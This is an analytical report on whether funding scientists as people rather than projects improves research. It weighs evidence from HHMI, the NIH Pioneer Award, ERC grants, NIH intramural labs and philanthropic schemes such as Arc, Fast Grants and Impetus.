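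They therefore asked a national sample of professors how they would use an imaginary grant of random size and length. Longer grants made professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but only if they already had tenure. Larger grants led professors to expand their current projects, while smaller ones led them towards less related work. Changing a grant's size or length by 15–30% shifted the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 of grant money to extend the grant by a year.

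The respondents were answering about hypothetical money, and an HHMI appointment differs from an R01 by far more than 30%. Still, the survey makes it hard to believe that a longer term alone would transform what people work on. It also gives some reason to think that HHMI's leniency works best for people who already have secure jobs.

Ricón suggested testing whether stable funding helps by studying the NIH's own staff scientists, who do research in the agency's laboratories without having to apply for grants. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*, have since compared 1,594 grants within the agency with 97,054 grants to outside institutions. The outside grants produced more publications and citations per dollar, while the internal ones produced more research that influenced later clinical work. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect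 of stable funding, because the two systems also employ different people to do different kinds of research, but it provides no evidence that such funding produces more highly cited work per dollar.

The shift in HHMI investigators' keywords suggests that they used their freedom to change direction. Money also helps with this, because a new subject may need new equipment. To isolate the effect of freedom, a funder would have to give similar people the same sum and let only some of them change topic without asking. According to Azoulay and Li, only carefully designed experiments can determine the value of this flexibility. HHMI investigators may not have been completely free, either. Ricón heard, only as an anecdote, of one who resigned, apparently because HHMI had pushed for newer and fancier tools than the work needed.

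The effect of feedback is no easier to separate, because every HHMI investigator faced the same kind of panel. If the better students came because of the appointment, they are part of its effect, but HHMI may have drawn them away from other good laboratories. Those laboratories would then have lost some of what the investigators gained, and a funder that extended the scheme to thousands of people could not give them all the same advantage.

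A later study, *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2012), isolated only one component, prestige, by looking at citations to papers that scientists had published before HHMI appointed them. The appointment could not have improved those papers, so any extra citations, compared with similar papers by other scientists, must have come from the author's new standing. Grant, in *The HHMI Bump*, reports that the study covered 424 investigators and more than 3,600 of their papers. Those published just before the appointment received 12% more citations than expected. The increase was larger for papers in new areas or lower-profile journals, perhaps because readers rely more on the author's name there.

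The 12% gain in citations can't be compared directly with the 43% increase, which counts only papers above a high citation threshold. Among highly cited papers, doubling the threshold cuts the number above it to roughly a quarter. At that rate, adding 12% to every paper's citations would put about 25% more papers over the threshold. The true increase is probably smaller, because top papers tend to appear in prominent journals, where prestige made less difference. It also depends on whether papers written after the appointment got the same boost. Still, prestige alone might account for a noticeable part of the increase in top papers.

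The prestige study used many more HHMI investigators than the original 73, but it did not test whether the appointment improved their later work. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the main comparison on later groups of investigators.

### Which comparison would settle it?

Azoulay and Li discuss several ways to separate a grant's effect from the funder's choice of people. These designs differ in how they deal with the jury's private knowledge and in whose results they describe.

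| Design | What researchers compare | Whom the answer covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Funded scientists and others with similar records | Funded scientists who have close counterparts | The jury may know things the records omit |
| Difference-in-differences | Changes in output in the two groups | Funded scientists in general, including the top-ranked | The groups might have drifted apart anyway |
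| Finalists as controls | Winners and people who lost at a late stage | Scientists in serious contention | The final choice may reflect real differences |
| Regression discontinuity | Near wins and near misses | Applicants close to the funding line | It says little about the top-ranked |
| Lottery | Winners and losers of a random draw | Everyone who entered the draw | Funders may keep their favourites out of it |

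HHMI's own rejected finalists would have made better controls than prize winners, because they had got through most of the same process. Heggeness and co-authors (2019) used similar controls in a study of 3,075 medical graduates who applied to an NIH training programme during the Vietnam War. They compared those who attended with those who passed a first screen but were then turned down. The trainees later gained publications, citations and grants at a much higher rate. But if a jury can tell which finalists are stronger, the controls will be weaker from the start. Rejected finalists for the NIH's Pioneer Award, for example, had slightly weaker citation records than the winners even before the award.

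A regression discontinuity design compares applicants just above a funding cutoff with those just below it. Suppose a panel ranks 100 applicants and can fund 20. It will usually see little difference between numbers 20 and 21, and would have funded both with a slightly larger budget. If applicants who barely won later do much better than those who barely missed, the grant is the likely reason. This design is especially useful because the ranking already reflects whatever the panel knew about the applicants that the economists did not.

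But the result applies to applicants ranked near number 20, around the funding line. It provides very little evidence about number 1, and the case for person-based funding is mostly about the top applicants. They might gain the most from freedom because they have the best ideas, or the least because other funders would be eager to support them.

In *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023) studied grants from the European Research Council, which judges both the scientist and the proposal. They found no significant effect on output for applicants near the funding cutoff, but a difference-in-differences comparison showed gains in some fields, apparently driven by the top-ranked applicants. As with HHMI, the grants may have helped those applicants most, or the panels may have given the top ranks to people who were about to pull ahead anyway.

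A null result at the funding cutoff can also mean that rejected applicants found other money. Ghirelli and colleagues cite work by Jacob and Lefgren, who found that NIH grants had no significant effect on researchers' total publications or citations, and suspected that rejected applicants had other sources of funding. Ganguli, by contrast, found that small grants greatly increased publications by scientists in the former Soviet Union, who had almost no other funding available. A rejected HHMI finalist would probably still have NIH grants, so a comparison at HHMI's cutoff would measure the advantage of an appointment over ordinary funding. That is the right comparison for this question, but HHMI chooses so few people at a time that researchers would have to pool many rounds to find enough applicants just above and below the cutoff.

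A lottery gives winners and losers the same mix of strong and ordinary scientists on average, even if no one can tell which are which. Azoulay and Li suggest screening out weak applications first and drawing at random from the rest. The result would then apply to the applicants who passed the screen. A lottery among HHMI's finalists would therefore give the best evidence of whether HHMI improves the kind of scientist it wants to fund.

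The lottery would need to be large, however. The investigator with 144 top-1% papers contributes about two papers to the average of 21 per investigator, so the results of a small lottery could depend heavily on which group one such person landed in. Azoulay and Li acknowledge this difficulty but still want funders to run experiments before adopting new practices. They include "people not projects" among the funding fads that need such a test, although Azoulay co-wrote the study that supporters of the approach cite most.

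### What if it was all selection?

Even if HHMI's support added nothing and the jury's choices produced the whole gap, the result would still be important, because it would mean that funders can detect ability that a scientist's measured record does not show. In the invented example, 20 people picked at random from those with three past hits would produce about 36 hits in the next decade, while the jury's 20 would produce 62.

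Those 62 hits would have happened without the grant, though. A funder's skill at picking people is valuable only if its support then changes what they do.

The jury might also have detected good management rather than research taste. It had years of independent papers to read, so even if it was very good at choosing among people with such records, it might be no better than anyone else at choosing among beginners.

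## What do other person-based schemes show?

Several public funders have adopted parts of HHMI's approach. Their awards are usually larger, longer and more flexible than an R01, but applicants must still propose a research idea, so selection depends less on the person alone than it does at HHMI. The results are mostly less impressive than HHMI's, but they provide more evidence about who wins and who loses when a funder judges people.

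### The Pioneer Award

The NIH started the Director's Pioneer Award in 2004, amid worries that its ordinary peer review had become too cautious. Winners get $500,000 a year for five years and don't have to submit a budget. The award is for exceptionally creative scientists, but applicants must also propose a pioneering approach to a major problem. In the early rounds, finalists gave a 15-minute presentation to outside experts, who sorted them into three tiers. NIH leaders made the final choice, partly by considering whether a finalist could get the money elsewhere. The award therefore gives winners the freedom of person-based funding, but the NIH chooses them partly for an idea.

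*An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director's Pioneer* (Lal, Wilson and colleagues, 2012) studied the 35 Pioneer Awards made from 2004 to 2006. It compared the winners with 30 rejected finalists, 39 scientists whom HHMI appointed in 2005, and 35 holders of new R01s on similar topics. It also drew 30 random sets of R01s, each costing about as much as all the Pioneer Awards together, to see what the same money would have bought in ordinary grants.

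The researchers matched the R01 holders to the Pioneers on topic, career length, university prestige, earlier NIH funding and early-career prizes. The two groups also had similar numbers of papers and citations at the start, although the researchers had not matched on these. They could not match on award size, because only 2% of new R01s were as large as a Pioneer Award, and about 85% of those near that size paid for clinical research, whereas the Pioneers did more basic research.

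Lal and colleagues then asked 94 experts to rate the five best papers from each Pioneer Award, matched R01 and HHMI investigator. The experts did not know who had funded each paper, but they could see its authors and journal. They rated the Pioneers' papers significantly above the R01 papers for both impact and innovative methods, and none of the R01 sets ranked near the top. HHMI investigators' individual papers scored higher than the Pioneers' for impact, but about the same for innovation.

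The comparison with R01s favoured the Pioneers because they had more papers from which to choose five. The average Pioneer Award produced about 15 papers, compared with eight for a matched R01. If papers in both groups came from the same distribution of quality, the best five of 15 would be at about the 81st percentile on average, and the best five of eight at about the 67th. The Pioneers' selection would then look clearly better even though their typical paper was no better.

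The papers were also chosen differently. Most Pioneers picked their own, while NIH staff picked papers for about a third of the R01s and the rest were selected using a formula based on journals and citations. Papers in more prestigious journals also got higher ratings. The experts may have been influenced by the journal's name, although better papers tend to get into more prestigious journals.

### What did the Pioneers' money buy?

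The comparison with random R01s shows what the NIH gave up to pay for the Pioneer awards. The 35 Pioneer grants produced 266 papers, about half the 530 from a typical random set of 86 R01s. But the Pioneer papers received 5,031 citations, not far below the random set's 5,757. The median Pioneer paper had 11 citations, compared with seven in a typical random set. At the 90th percentile, the figures were 55 and 32.

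The real shortfall in papers is probably smaller. These counts come from an NIH database that stopped at the end of 2010, and Pioneers tended to publish later in their grants than R01 holders. When Lal and colleagues searched more widely and included 2011, the Pioneers' total rose from 266 to 518, while the matched R01s' rose only from 266 to 295. If the random sets had grown at the same rate as the matched R01s, they would have reached, as a rough estimate, 590 papers, only 14% more than the Pioneers.

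The random R01 holders differed from the Pioneers in career length and type of institution, so the comparison shows what the NIH got for its money, but not whether the award or the choice of people produced it. The matched R01s are better for separating the two, and the Pioneers had no significant advantage over them in papers or citations per dollar. The Pioneers did have more outstanding successes, with several papers cited over 400 times, while no paper from the matched R01s had more than 281 citations. One would hope for this from riskier work, though a few laboratories could account for it.

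Comparing the Pioneers with the rejected finalists is the best check on selection. The two groups published about the same number of papers after the award. By the end of 2011, 10% of the Pioneers' papers had at least 86 citations, compared with 3% of the finalists'. But the difference in total citations per scientist was not statistically significant, even though the evaluation's closing summary reports that the Pioneers had more.

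The gap is clear only when every paper is treated as a separate observation. This exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because papers from one laboratory share the same ideas, staff and reputation. But with so few scientists in each group, even a fairly large effect per scientist could have gone undetected. Lal and colleagues also didn't know how much money the finalists got elsewhere, or whether they pursued their ideas anyway.

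HHMI investigators did better than Pioneers on several measures. They published a median of 37 papers after appointment, compared with 21.5 for Pioneers. But each HHMI investigator got about $960,000 a year, including salary and equipment, while a Pioneer got about $600,000, including salary. After Lal and colleagues adjusted for HHMI and NIH funding, the two groups had similar numbers of papers and citations per dollar. The calculation uses average budgets and leaves out other funders, but it suggests that much of HHMI's lead came from spending more on each scientist.

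The award may also have changed researchers' topics less than its name suggests. Lal and colleagues compared the wording of papers from each group with that of other NIH-funded research, and found the Pioneers' work no more unusual than anyone else's. The Pioneers may have used more innovative methods, as the experts judged, but they apparently applied them to fairly familiar subjects.

### Near the ERC's funding line

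European Research Council (ERC) grants are much more common than Pioneer Awards, so evaluations of them can use data on thousands of applicants. The ERC began in 2007 with a mission to support "high risk/high gain" research. Early-career scientists can apply for five-year Starting Grants of up to €1.5 million, and established scientists can apply for five-year Advanced Grants of up to €2.5 million.

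The European Research Council (ERC) gives its winners much of the freedom of a person-based scheme, but its final choice leans towards the project. Applicants propose their own topics, and winners choose their own teams. A panel first reads a short proposal and a CV. Outside experts then review the full proposal, and the project counts for more at this stage. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, put the overall success rate for 2007 to 2013 at slightly above 10%.

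Ghirelli and colleagues followed 6,777 applicants from those years who had reached the second stage, for up to nine years after they applied. They found no general effect near the funding line. The one exception was among early-career physicists, where those who narrowly won published more papers and had a higher h-index than those who narrowly lost. The h-index is the largest number h for which a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each.

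The exception is probably weak evidence of an effect. The economists tested five measures of output for each of 22 combinations of field and grant type, which makes 110 tests. If no grant had any effect, about five or six of these would still be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The actual number could vary a lot because the tests overlap, but two positive results in one field are not surprising.

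The study's choice of control group makes the overall null result more convincing. It excluded rejected applicants who later won an ERC grant, which removed 720 applications. These applicants were probably among the strongest of those rejected, so excluding them should have made the grants look more effective than they were. Even so, applicants who narrowly won a grant did not do significantly better overall. The samples in individual fields are small, however, and the study can't rule out modest gains.

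Narrow losers may have kept up because they found other support. In the nine years after the decision, their papers acknowledged about as many funders as the narrow winners' papers, though fewer European ones. The economists could not measure how much money the funders gave, and some of the funders had supported co-authors.

The comparison that includes higher-ranked applicants is more favourable. Ghirelli and colleagues compared changes in output between all the winners and the better half of the rejected applicants. After nine years, winners had gained in chemistry, medicine, the earth and space sciences, and two areas of the social sciences and humanities. Significant effects generally took at least seven years to appear, even longer than at HHMI.

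The top-ranked winners seem to have driven these gains. The authors point out that the gains came in fields with expensive laboratories or fieldwork. If those costs explain the gains, rather than the panels' skill at spotting talent, the money may have helped more than the freedom.

### Did the ERC choose people who explore?

A person-based funder that wants exploration should at least not be less likely to fund people who have explored before. But Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025), in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, found that ERC applicants with a history of highly novel research were less likely to win than those without one. The penalty applied even among applicants with excellent publications, and it was larger for early-career applicants and for those outside the top host institutions.

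To measure novelty, the economists looked for papers whose references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. A hypothetical example is the first paper to cite both a journal of soil chemistry and a journal of speech disorders. They gave higher scores to more distant pairs and counted a paper as highly novel if it ranked in the top 1% of its field. They put applicants in the novel group if they had published at least one such paper in the five years before applying.

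Earlier work on this measure, which Veugelers and colleagues describe, suggests why panels might overlook such people. Highly novel papers take longer to attract citations, tend to appear in less prestigious journals and draw more of their readers from other fields. Each ERC panel covers particular disciplines and assesses 100 to 200 applications in the first stage. The ERC doesn't ask for citation counts, but many applicants list them and panel members often look them up. A panel that uses these counts will underrate somebody whose best work hasn't yet been widely cited.

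Highly novel papers get more citations on average than other papers, but their citation counts also vary more, and they are more likely to end up among the least cited. A panel might therefore think it prudent to avoid the people who write them, but a funder that wants breakthroughs and makes enough grants for the failures to average out has little reason to do so.

Novelty is an imperfect measure of research taste, since an unusual combination of references may just be a bad idea. The measure is also noisy. The average applicant had 18 papers in the five years before applying, and about 1% of applicants' papers were highly novel. If the highly novel papers were spread at random, someone with 18 papers would have about a one in six chance of having at least one. Many people in the novel group may therefore have been fairly conventional scientists. This kind of noise usually makes a relationship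 look weaker, so the penalty for scientists who consistently do novel work could be larger than the measured one.

A more serious problem is that the economists never saw the proposals. Scientists with novel records might have written less convincing ones, perhaps because unusual projects are harder to explain in a few pages. The result therefore can't fully explain why the ERC chose the scientists it did.

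The applicants had 3.7% of their papers in the most-cited 1%, but their share of highly novel papers was the same as the world average. The ERC's slogan may have done little to attract exploratory researchers. One panel member advised applicants not to take the slogan at face value and to remember feasibility.

Veugelers and colleagues also tested whether the grants made people more adventurous. In the 2025 version, they found a significant increase in highly novel research only among early-career winners, and part of it came from unsuccessful applicants producing less of this research. Suppose winners and losers would each have written ten highly novel papers without the grants, but the losers wrote only seven after being rejected. A comparison of the two groups would show a difference of three papers, even if the winners still wrote ten. The researchers cautiously suggest that rejected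 applicants had learned that novelty isn't rewarded.

If that is right, a funder can reduce exploration among the people it rejects, who are about 90% of applicants, while appearing to encourage it among those it funds. Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz are more pessimistic in a conference poster, *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science?* They found that ERC funding did not increase novelty compared with equally excellent unfunded applicants, and that the funded researchers relied more on established knowledge.

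### Support without separate projects

The NIH's own laboratories come closer to pure person-based funding than either award. Their senior investigators don't apply for grants; instead, boards of outside scientists review their performance, usually every four years. The NIH spent about $5 billion on this internal research in 2022, compared with $39 billion on outside research.

Zheng and colleagues found that outside grants did better on papers and citations per dollar, while internal projects did better on clinical influence. The clinical advantage appeared only after they adjusted for topic, investigator and collaborations. Before adjustment, internal projects at best matched outside grants on clinical citations. The adjusted pattern held when they paired each internal project with the outside grant closest to it in topic, publication record and history of collaboration.

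Pairing can't remove every difference between the two groups. The NIH hires scientists whose interests suit its mission, and many of them work beside its research hospital. Outside grants also look cheaper than they are because universities pay part of the cost. Zheng and colleagues raised the estimate of universities' overheads by 30% to allow for this, which narrowed the gap in papers and citations but didn't close it. They also ruled out the idea that internal scientists influence clinical work simply by studying people more, because the longer internal projects were less focused on humans than the outside ones.

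The National Institute of General Medical Sciences, another part of the NIH, has tried a less drastic scheme for outside researchers, the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA, or R35). It replaces a scientist's separate grants from the institute with a single award, usually for five years. Applicants describe their laboratory's overall programme without listing specific aims, and winners can follow new questions within the institute's field. Reviewers still consider the programme, so MIRA falls between the R01 and the HHMI appointment.

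MIRA could be a better test of the effect of freedom than HHMI because the award is meant to replace existing grants rather than add a large sum to them. But scientists choose whether to apply, and those who expect to change direction have the most to gain. If MIRA holders explored more than R01 holders, some of the difference could come from who chose to apply.

### Who wins when reviewers judge the person?

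Canada provides the clearest evidence. In 2014 its main public funder of health research, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, began offering Foundation Grants, which gave established researchers up to seven years of support for a whole programme of work. In the first stage, three quarters of the score depended on the applicant's leadership, productivity and earlier contributions. Reviewers of the separate Project Grants focused on the proposed research.

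Witteman and colleagues (2019), in *Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?*, compared outcomes across 23,918 applications to the old and new programmes. After adjusting for age and field, they found that men's success rate was 0.9 percentage points higher than women's in both the old programmes and Project Grants, but 4.0 points higher in Foundation Grants. The funder discontinued Foundation Grants in 2019.

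Applicants chose which competition to enter, so the two pools may have differed in ways that age and field don't capture. The larger gap could also reflect CV differences that had built up over many years, as well as bias among the reviewers. Either way, a funder that relies on the CV passes on earlier advantages. The comparison covers only who won, so it can't show whether the Foundation Grants led to better research.

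A study from Japan suggests that status also affects which ideas people pursue. Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018) compared competitive project grants with block funding, which an institution receives as a lump sum and distributes internally. Veugelers and colleagues explain that the study measured a paper's novelty by how rarely other papers cited the same pairs of references. Research from competitive grants was more novel on average, but only among higher-status researchers, such as senior scientists and men. Among junior researchers and women, competitive funding was associated with less novel work.

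Nobody assigned these researchers to grants or block funding. A junior scientist might put a safe idea in a grant application and save a stranger one for block funding. The grant would then have changed which funding supported the idea, but not whether the work got done. Block funding also mostly supports people an institution has already hired, so it isn't person-based in the sense of a funder choosing exceptional individuals.

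Still, the result is consistent with the ERC's larger penalty for novelty among early-career applicants. Reviewers seem to give well-known researchers more latitude. Stable money may therefore increase originality most among people who would struggle to win it in a competition based on reputation.

In Myers and Tham's survey, by contrast, longer grants made professors more willing to take risks only if they had tenure. Someone without a permanent job still has to impress an employer, and may not dare to use the freedom a grant provides. Part of the disagreement may be because an ERC Starting Grant can help its holder get a permanent post, while a slightly longer grant probably can't.

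### The US government's changes in 2026

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US government's main funder of basic research outside medicine, will let more "exceptional researchers" request awards of five years or longer, according to *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone 2026). The option is part of more than $1.5 billion of funding opportunities that the agency released in August 2026. Stone, who is performing the duties of the agency's director, argues that long awards reduce paperwork and give researchers the security to try ambitious work that may not produce steady results.

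His passage on longer awards cites no studies. The evidence he cites elsewhere concerns peer review, including work by Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) on how well reviewers identify risky projects and a 2012 study of their difficulty with unusually large proposals. That evidence is a reason to try new kinds of review, such as the NSF's planned "Golden Tickets", which will let one reviewer champion a proposal that the rest of the panel might reject. A golden ticket relies on the reviewer's taste at least as much as on the applicant's.

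The NSF still plans to fund projects. Stone also plans more short grants with quick decisions and more funding tied to technical milestones. The agency wants to match the type of support to the type of research. This is sensible, but the evidence from the ERC and the Pioneer Award is little help in deciding which researchers should get the long awards.

The NIH is expanding its own laboratories, which already work without grant applications. Under *Generation Discovery*, it plans to recruit 100 early-career investigators to them over three years and get them off the "grant treadmill". It will recruit through its usual searches, and everyone hired for the relevant posts will join the scheme automatically, so it is unclear how many of the 100 would have joined the NIH anyway.

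NIH argues for its internal programme by describing the advantages of working there, such as more time for research and access to its hospital, rather than by citing studies. The results from Zheng and colleagues support the programme if its purpose is to influence clinical work, but count against it if the purpose is to produce more highly cited discoveries for the same money. These results are fairly relevant because new internal projects of the kind Zheng and colleagues studied typically begin when NIH hires a new investigator.

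### What each comparison identifies

| Scheme | Comparison group | Result | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer Award | Matched R01s | Higher expert ratings; similar papers and citations per dollar | The award's money and freedom together, plus any hidden selection |
| Pioneer Award | Random R01s of equal cost | Fewer papers, similar total citations | What the NIH's money bought, including the choice of people |
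| Pioneer Award | Rejected finalists | More citations per paper; no significant difference per scientist | The closest estimate of a treatment effect, from a small sample |
| Pioneer Award | HHMI investigators | HHMI ahead in papers, but level per dollar | How far HHMI's lead exceeds its extra spending |
| ERC grants | Near misses | No significant effect on output, except for early-career physicists | The treatment effect near the funding line |
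| ERC grants | Higher-ranked rejected applicants | Gains in some fields, mainly for top-ranked winners | A treatment effect, plus any skill at spotting people about to improve |
| ERC selection | Applicants without highly novel papers | Novel applicants less likely to win | Whom panels chose, but not their reasons |
| NIH internal research | Outside grants | Fewer papers and citations per dollar, but more clinical influence | The difference between two systems, not the effect of freedom alone |
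| Canada's Foundation Grants | Older programmes and Project Grants | A larger gap between men and women | How judging the person may change who wins |
| Japanese competitive grants | Block funding | More novel work from high-status researchers, less from others | A link between funding, status and novelty, which may not be causal |

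## Which philanthropic funders have backed people first since 2020, and with what results?

Private donors can trust researchers more than public agencies do, because they don't have to justify every failure to taxpayers. Since 2020 several have started programmes that do this, offering anything from an eight-year job to a grant within days. The programmes below have mostly published lists of recipients, counts of papers and recipients' opinions of the funding. None seems to have published a comparison between the people it chose and similar people it turned down. The published results therefore add little to the evidence on whether freedom makes researchers more productive, but they give some idea of whom these funders choose.

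### An institute that employs scientists

The Arc Institute, a non-profit biomedical research centre in Palo Alto, California, is the closest of these programmes to HHMI. It launched in December 2021 with $650 million from donors. According to BioSpace's *New Non-Profit Snags Three Big Name Research Partnerships*, its founders were the biochemist Silvana Konermann, Patrick Hsu of UC Berkeley, and Patrick Collison, who co-founded the payments company Stripe.

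The Arc Institute hires its Core Investigators for renewable eight-year terms and lets them work on whatever they like within its mission of understanding complex diseases. According to *Arc’s Scientific Community*, each gets a guaranteed annual budget that fully supports a laboratory of up to 18 people. Unlike HHMI investigators, they work in the funder's own building, and they should need much less money from other sources.

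The Arc Institute's scheme is small and will be slow to produce evidence. Arc announced only its ninth Core Investigator in 2025, and nobody can complete an eight-year term before about the end of 2029. Until then, outsiders can't tell how Arc treats someone whose first term produced little. That treatment matters because the leniency of the first review at HHMI was a large part of what distinguished its appointment from an R01.

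Arc also has a cheaper scheme for Innovation Investigators, who keep their university posts and laboratories. Each gets a renewable five-year appointment with $1 million to spend as they choose. Per year, that is about an eighth of what HHMI now promises. Only faculty at Stanford, UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco are eligible, according to the Arc Institute.

### Fellowships paid through universities

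Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, runs the Schmidt Science Polymaths programme. It pays a winner's university $500,000 a year for up to five years to support part of a research group. Only two people had won before Schmidt Futures (2022), which then ran the programme, announced ten more.

Under Schmidt Sciences' guide for nominators, *Schmidt Science Polymaths* (2025), candidates must have gained tenure within the past three years and published in more than one field. They must also want to make a substantial change of discipline or method that they have not yet begun. They describe some possible projects, but the judges expect their directions to change. They also list at least eight referees who can vouch for their creativity, their adventurousness and their likelihood of finding excellent new directions with flexible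 money.

This comes close to explicitly asking for research taste. Success in several fields is a reasonable sign of it, since the candidate has had to choose problems well more than once. The eight referees are a weaker sign, because Weaver distrusted references and anyone who can name eight people to praise their adventurousness is probably already well connected.

Schmidt Sciences takes nominations from selected leading institutions and from individuals it approaches, then invites some of the nominees to apply. In the 2026 round, according to Penn State's *Schmidt Science Polymaths*, the university could nominate two people and held an internal contest to choose them. Schmidt Sciences received 117 applications in 2024 and made six awards, a success rate of about 5%. A researcher's actual chances are lower, because the 117 don't include people whose universities chose to nominate a colleague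 instead.

The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation uses an open call for its Experimental Physics Investigators programme, which chose its first cohort in 2022. Physicists at American institutions can apply within five years of first getting tenure. They submit a short pre-proposal, and the foundation invites some of them to write a full proposal. Winners get $1.25 million over five years, with extra money for equipment and enough flexibility to change course, according to UCSC's *Open Call* (2025). The programme is still running and added 21 investigators in October 2026 (Moore Foundation's *Room to take risks*).

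Both programmes choose people who have just gained job security, which fits Myers and Tham's survey result on tenure and risk-taking. But this also limits how much talent the funders can discover, because by the time candidates are eligible, a university has watched them for years and decided to offer them a permanent job.

Both funders offer little evidence of results beyond testimonials and the winners' credentials. In *Advancing Discovery*, Comfort (2025) quotes Shimon Kolkowitz, a 2024 Moore investigator, calling the award "exactly what we needed to attempt our complex experiments". He may well be right, but his statement doesn't show what the unsuccessful candidates would have done with the same money. The Polymaths would be hard to evaluate even with better data, because Schmidt Sciences expects them to keep raising other grants for their main work, so a famous paper from a Polymath's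 laboratory might owe nothing to the award.

### Scouts with budgets

The Hypothesis Fund, a non-profit that began in May 2022, relies on working scientists to find researchers to fund. Each of its first 17 "scouts" had 12 months to find other researchers with promising early ideas and $300,000 to award them, according to the University of Illinois' *New Funding Effort Will Deploy a Corps of Scientist 'Scouts'* (2022). A scout can recommend an idea before the researcher has any preliminary data. UMass Chan (2023) announced one early grant, which ran for 18 months. The fund's backers include Gates Ventures and the foundation of Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn. It was still making grants in April 2026.

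With this method, the funder needs to judge the taste of about 20 people, who then judge everyone else's. Like HHMI's jury, a good scout has the advantage of knowing things that a CV doesn't show. Someone who has heard a colleague think aloud about a half-formed idea may know more about it than a panel could learn from a proposal.

In *Early stage funding markets for science*, Asparouhova (2023) reports that several people she interviewed worried that scouts would fund their friends. She thought scouts would avoid favouritism because their reputations among their peers were at stake. That may prevent blatant cases, but a scout can favour familiar people in good faith because he or she understands their ideas best, and peers who know the same people may see nothing wrong with the choice.

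The University of Michigan's medical school copied the Hypothesis Fund but wrote stricter rules. Its scouts can't fund anyone they have worked with on a grant proposal in the past five years, and the school discourages them from choosing people in their own department or area of research. Anyone who asks a scout directly for money becomes ineligible. In the first year, 24 scouts put $3.2 million into 46 projects, about $70,000 each, according to Michigan Medicine's *Research Scouts*.

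These rules make favouritism harder, but they also waste some of the scouts' knowledge, because Michigan steers scouts away from the people they know most about, who are close colleagues and others in their field. The school later added pitch events, where researchers present ideas to the scouts in short talks. These events give researchers whom no scout knows a chance at funding, but they also move the scheme partly back towards a competition between proposals. Michigan's scouts and recipients also agree on milestones for each project, so the recipient has less freedom than an HHMI investigator.

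In early 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began another scout programme. It gave budgets to "regrantors", who could award the money at their own discretion. According to the fund's own assessment that June, reported by Asparouhova, most of the grants had gone to opportunities the staff would not otherwise have known about, but more than half of the regrantors had made no grants in their first three months. The programme ended suddenly in November 2022, when FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's team resigned, saying it could no longer process grants.

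The failure had nothing to do with the regrantors' choices, but it matters for person-based funding in general because the advance promise in Manso's model works only if researchers believe the donor will still have the money to honor it.

Funders are still adopting the idea of backing people first. Experiment Foundation, a science charity, invites applications to its *Field Building Accelerator* until 15 December 2026 from people who want to give grants in an emerging field. It plans to back at least 50 of them, giving each $70,000 to award as grants and $5,000 as payment for their work.

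### Small grants in days or weeks

Collison, Hsu and the economist Tyler Cowen started Fast Grants in April 2020 because they worried that the NIH was too slow to respond to Covid-19. They launched it ten days after having the idea, with four part-time staff and 20 outside reviewers. Scientists at academic institutions could ask for $10,000 to $500,000 and expect a decision within 48 hours, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*. The work had to be able to help with the pandemic within six months, but winners could spend the money as they liked.

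Fast Grants received about 4,000 serious applications and made about 260 grants in 2020, worth some $50 million in total. It was a project scheme with very loose conditions, since reviewers judged a short proposal, although they had only two days. The grants were open only to principal investigators, the scientists who lead laboratories, who were already working on Covid-19.

Fast Grants has the best-known results of these programmes. In Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), Cowen reports that 64% of recipients who replied to a survey said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant sped up their work by a few months. Fast Grants funded SalivaDirect, a successful Covid test from Yale, whose developers couldn't get money in time from their own school of public health.

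The 64% figure is encouraging but weak evidence. Only 81 of the 260 recipients seem to have answered. If 52 of them said the work depended on the grant, the share among all recipients could be as low as 20%. Recipients also have good reason to give favorable answers to a funder they might need again. Because they were all already working on Covid-19, most would presumably have done some other research on it without the grant. The survey didn't measure how much less useful that research would have been.

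By September 2021, more than 356 papers had credited Fast Grants, according to RealKM (2021). That is about 1.4 papers per grant, though a paper counts in full even if the grant paid for only a small part of it.

Fast Grants inspired Impetus Grants, which has funded research on ageing since 2021. In *An interview with Martin Borch Jensen, Co-founder of Gordian Biotechnology*, Borch Jensen, who also co-founded Impetus, told Kalil that Fast Grants seemed to achieve much the same as the NIH's year-long process. Impetus offers up to $500,000 and decides within three weeks. It usually funds a project if one reviewer strongly supports it, so the choice depends heavily on that reviewer's taste, much as it will with the NSF's planned golden tickets.

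Impetus Grants reports spending $34 million on 145 projects in three rounds, all now closed. More than 200 papers and preprints acknowledge its support, which is again about 1.4 per project. Impetus has also arranged for the journal GeroScience to publish results from its projects, including negative ones. This is a good idea, since negative results usually go unpublished. But both of Impetus's founders are among the three guest editors named in GeroScience's *Call for Papers*, which might make readers trust the collection less.

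Impetus Grants has been more candid than most funders about whether its projects needed its money. Its *Results of round 1* estimates that about 27% of the projects would not have found money from traditional sources, which means nearly three quarters might have. This is only the funder's guess, but a funder has little reason to guess low. The figure is much smaller than the 64% from Fast Grants, perhaps because Fast Grants operated in an emergency or because recipients overstate how much a grant mattered.

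ACX Grants, which the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander began in late 2021 with $250,000 of his own money, gives its recipients unusual freedom. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a small team that won a grant for a statistical method for complex clinical trials, then switched to AI safety and studying how AI models work internally after GPT-4 came out. Alexander comments there that the programme almost always approves such changes. Following up after one to three years is more than most small funders do, though the updates are largely the recipients' own reports.

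An older government programme, the NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research, offers a rough benchmark. According to the Good Science Project, a 2013 evaluation by Wagner and Alexander found that about one in ten of its grants led to transformative results. Whether that is a good return depends on how often the same money would have led to such results through ordinary grants.

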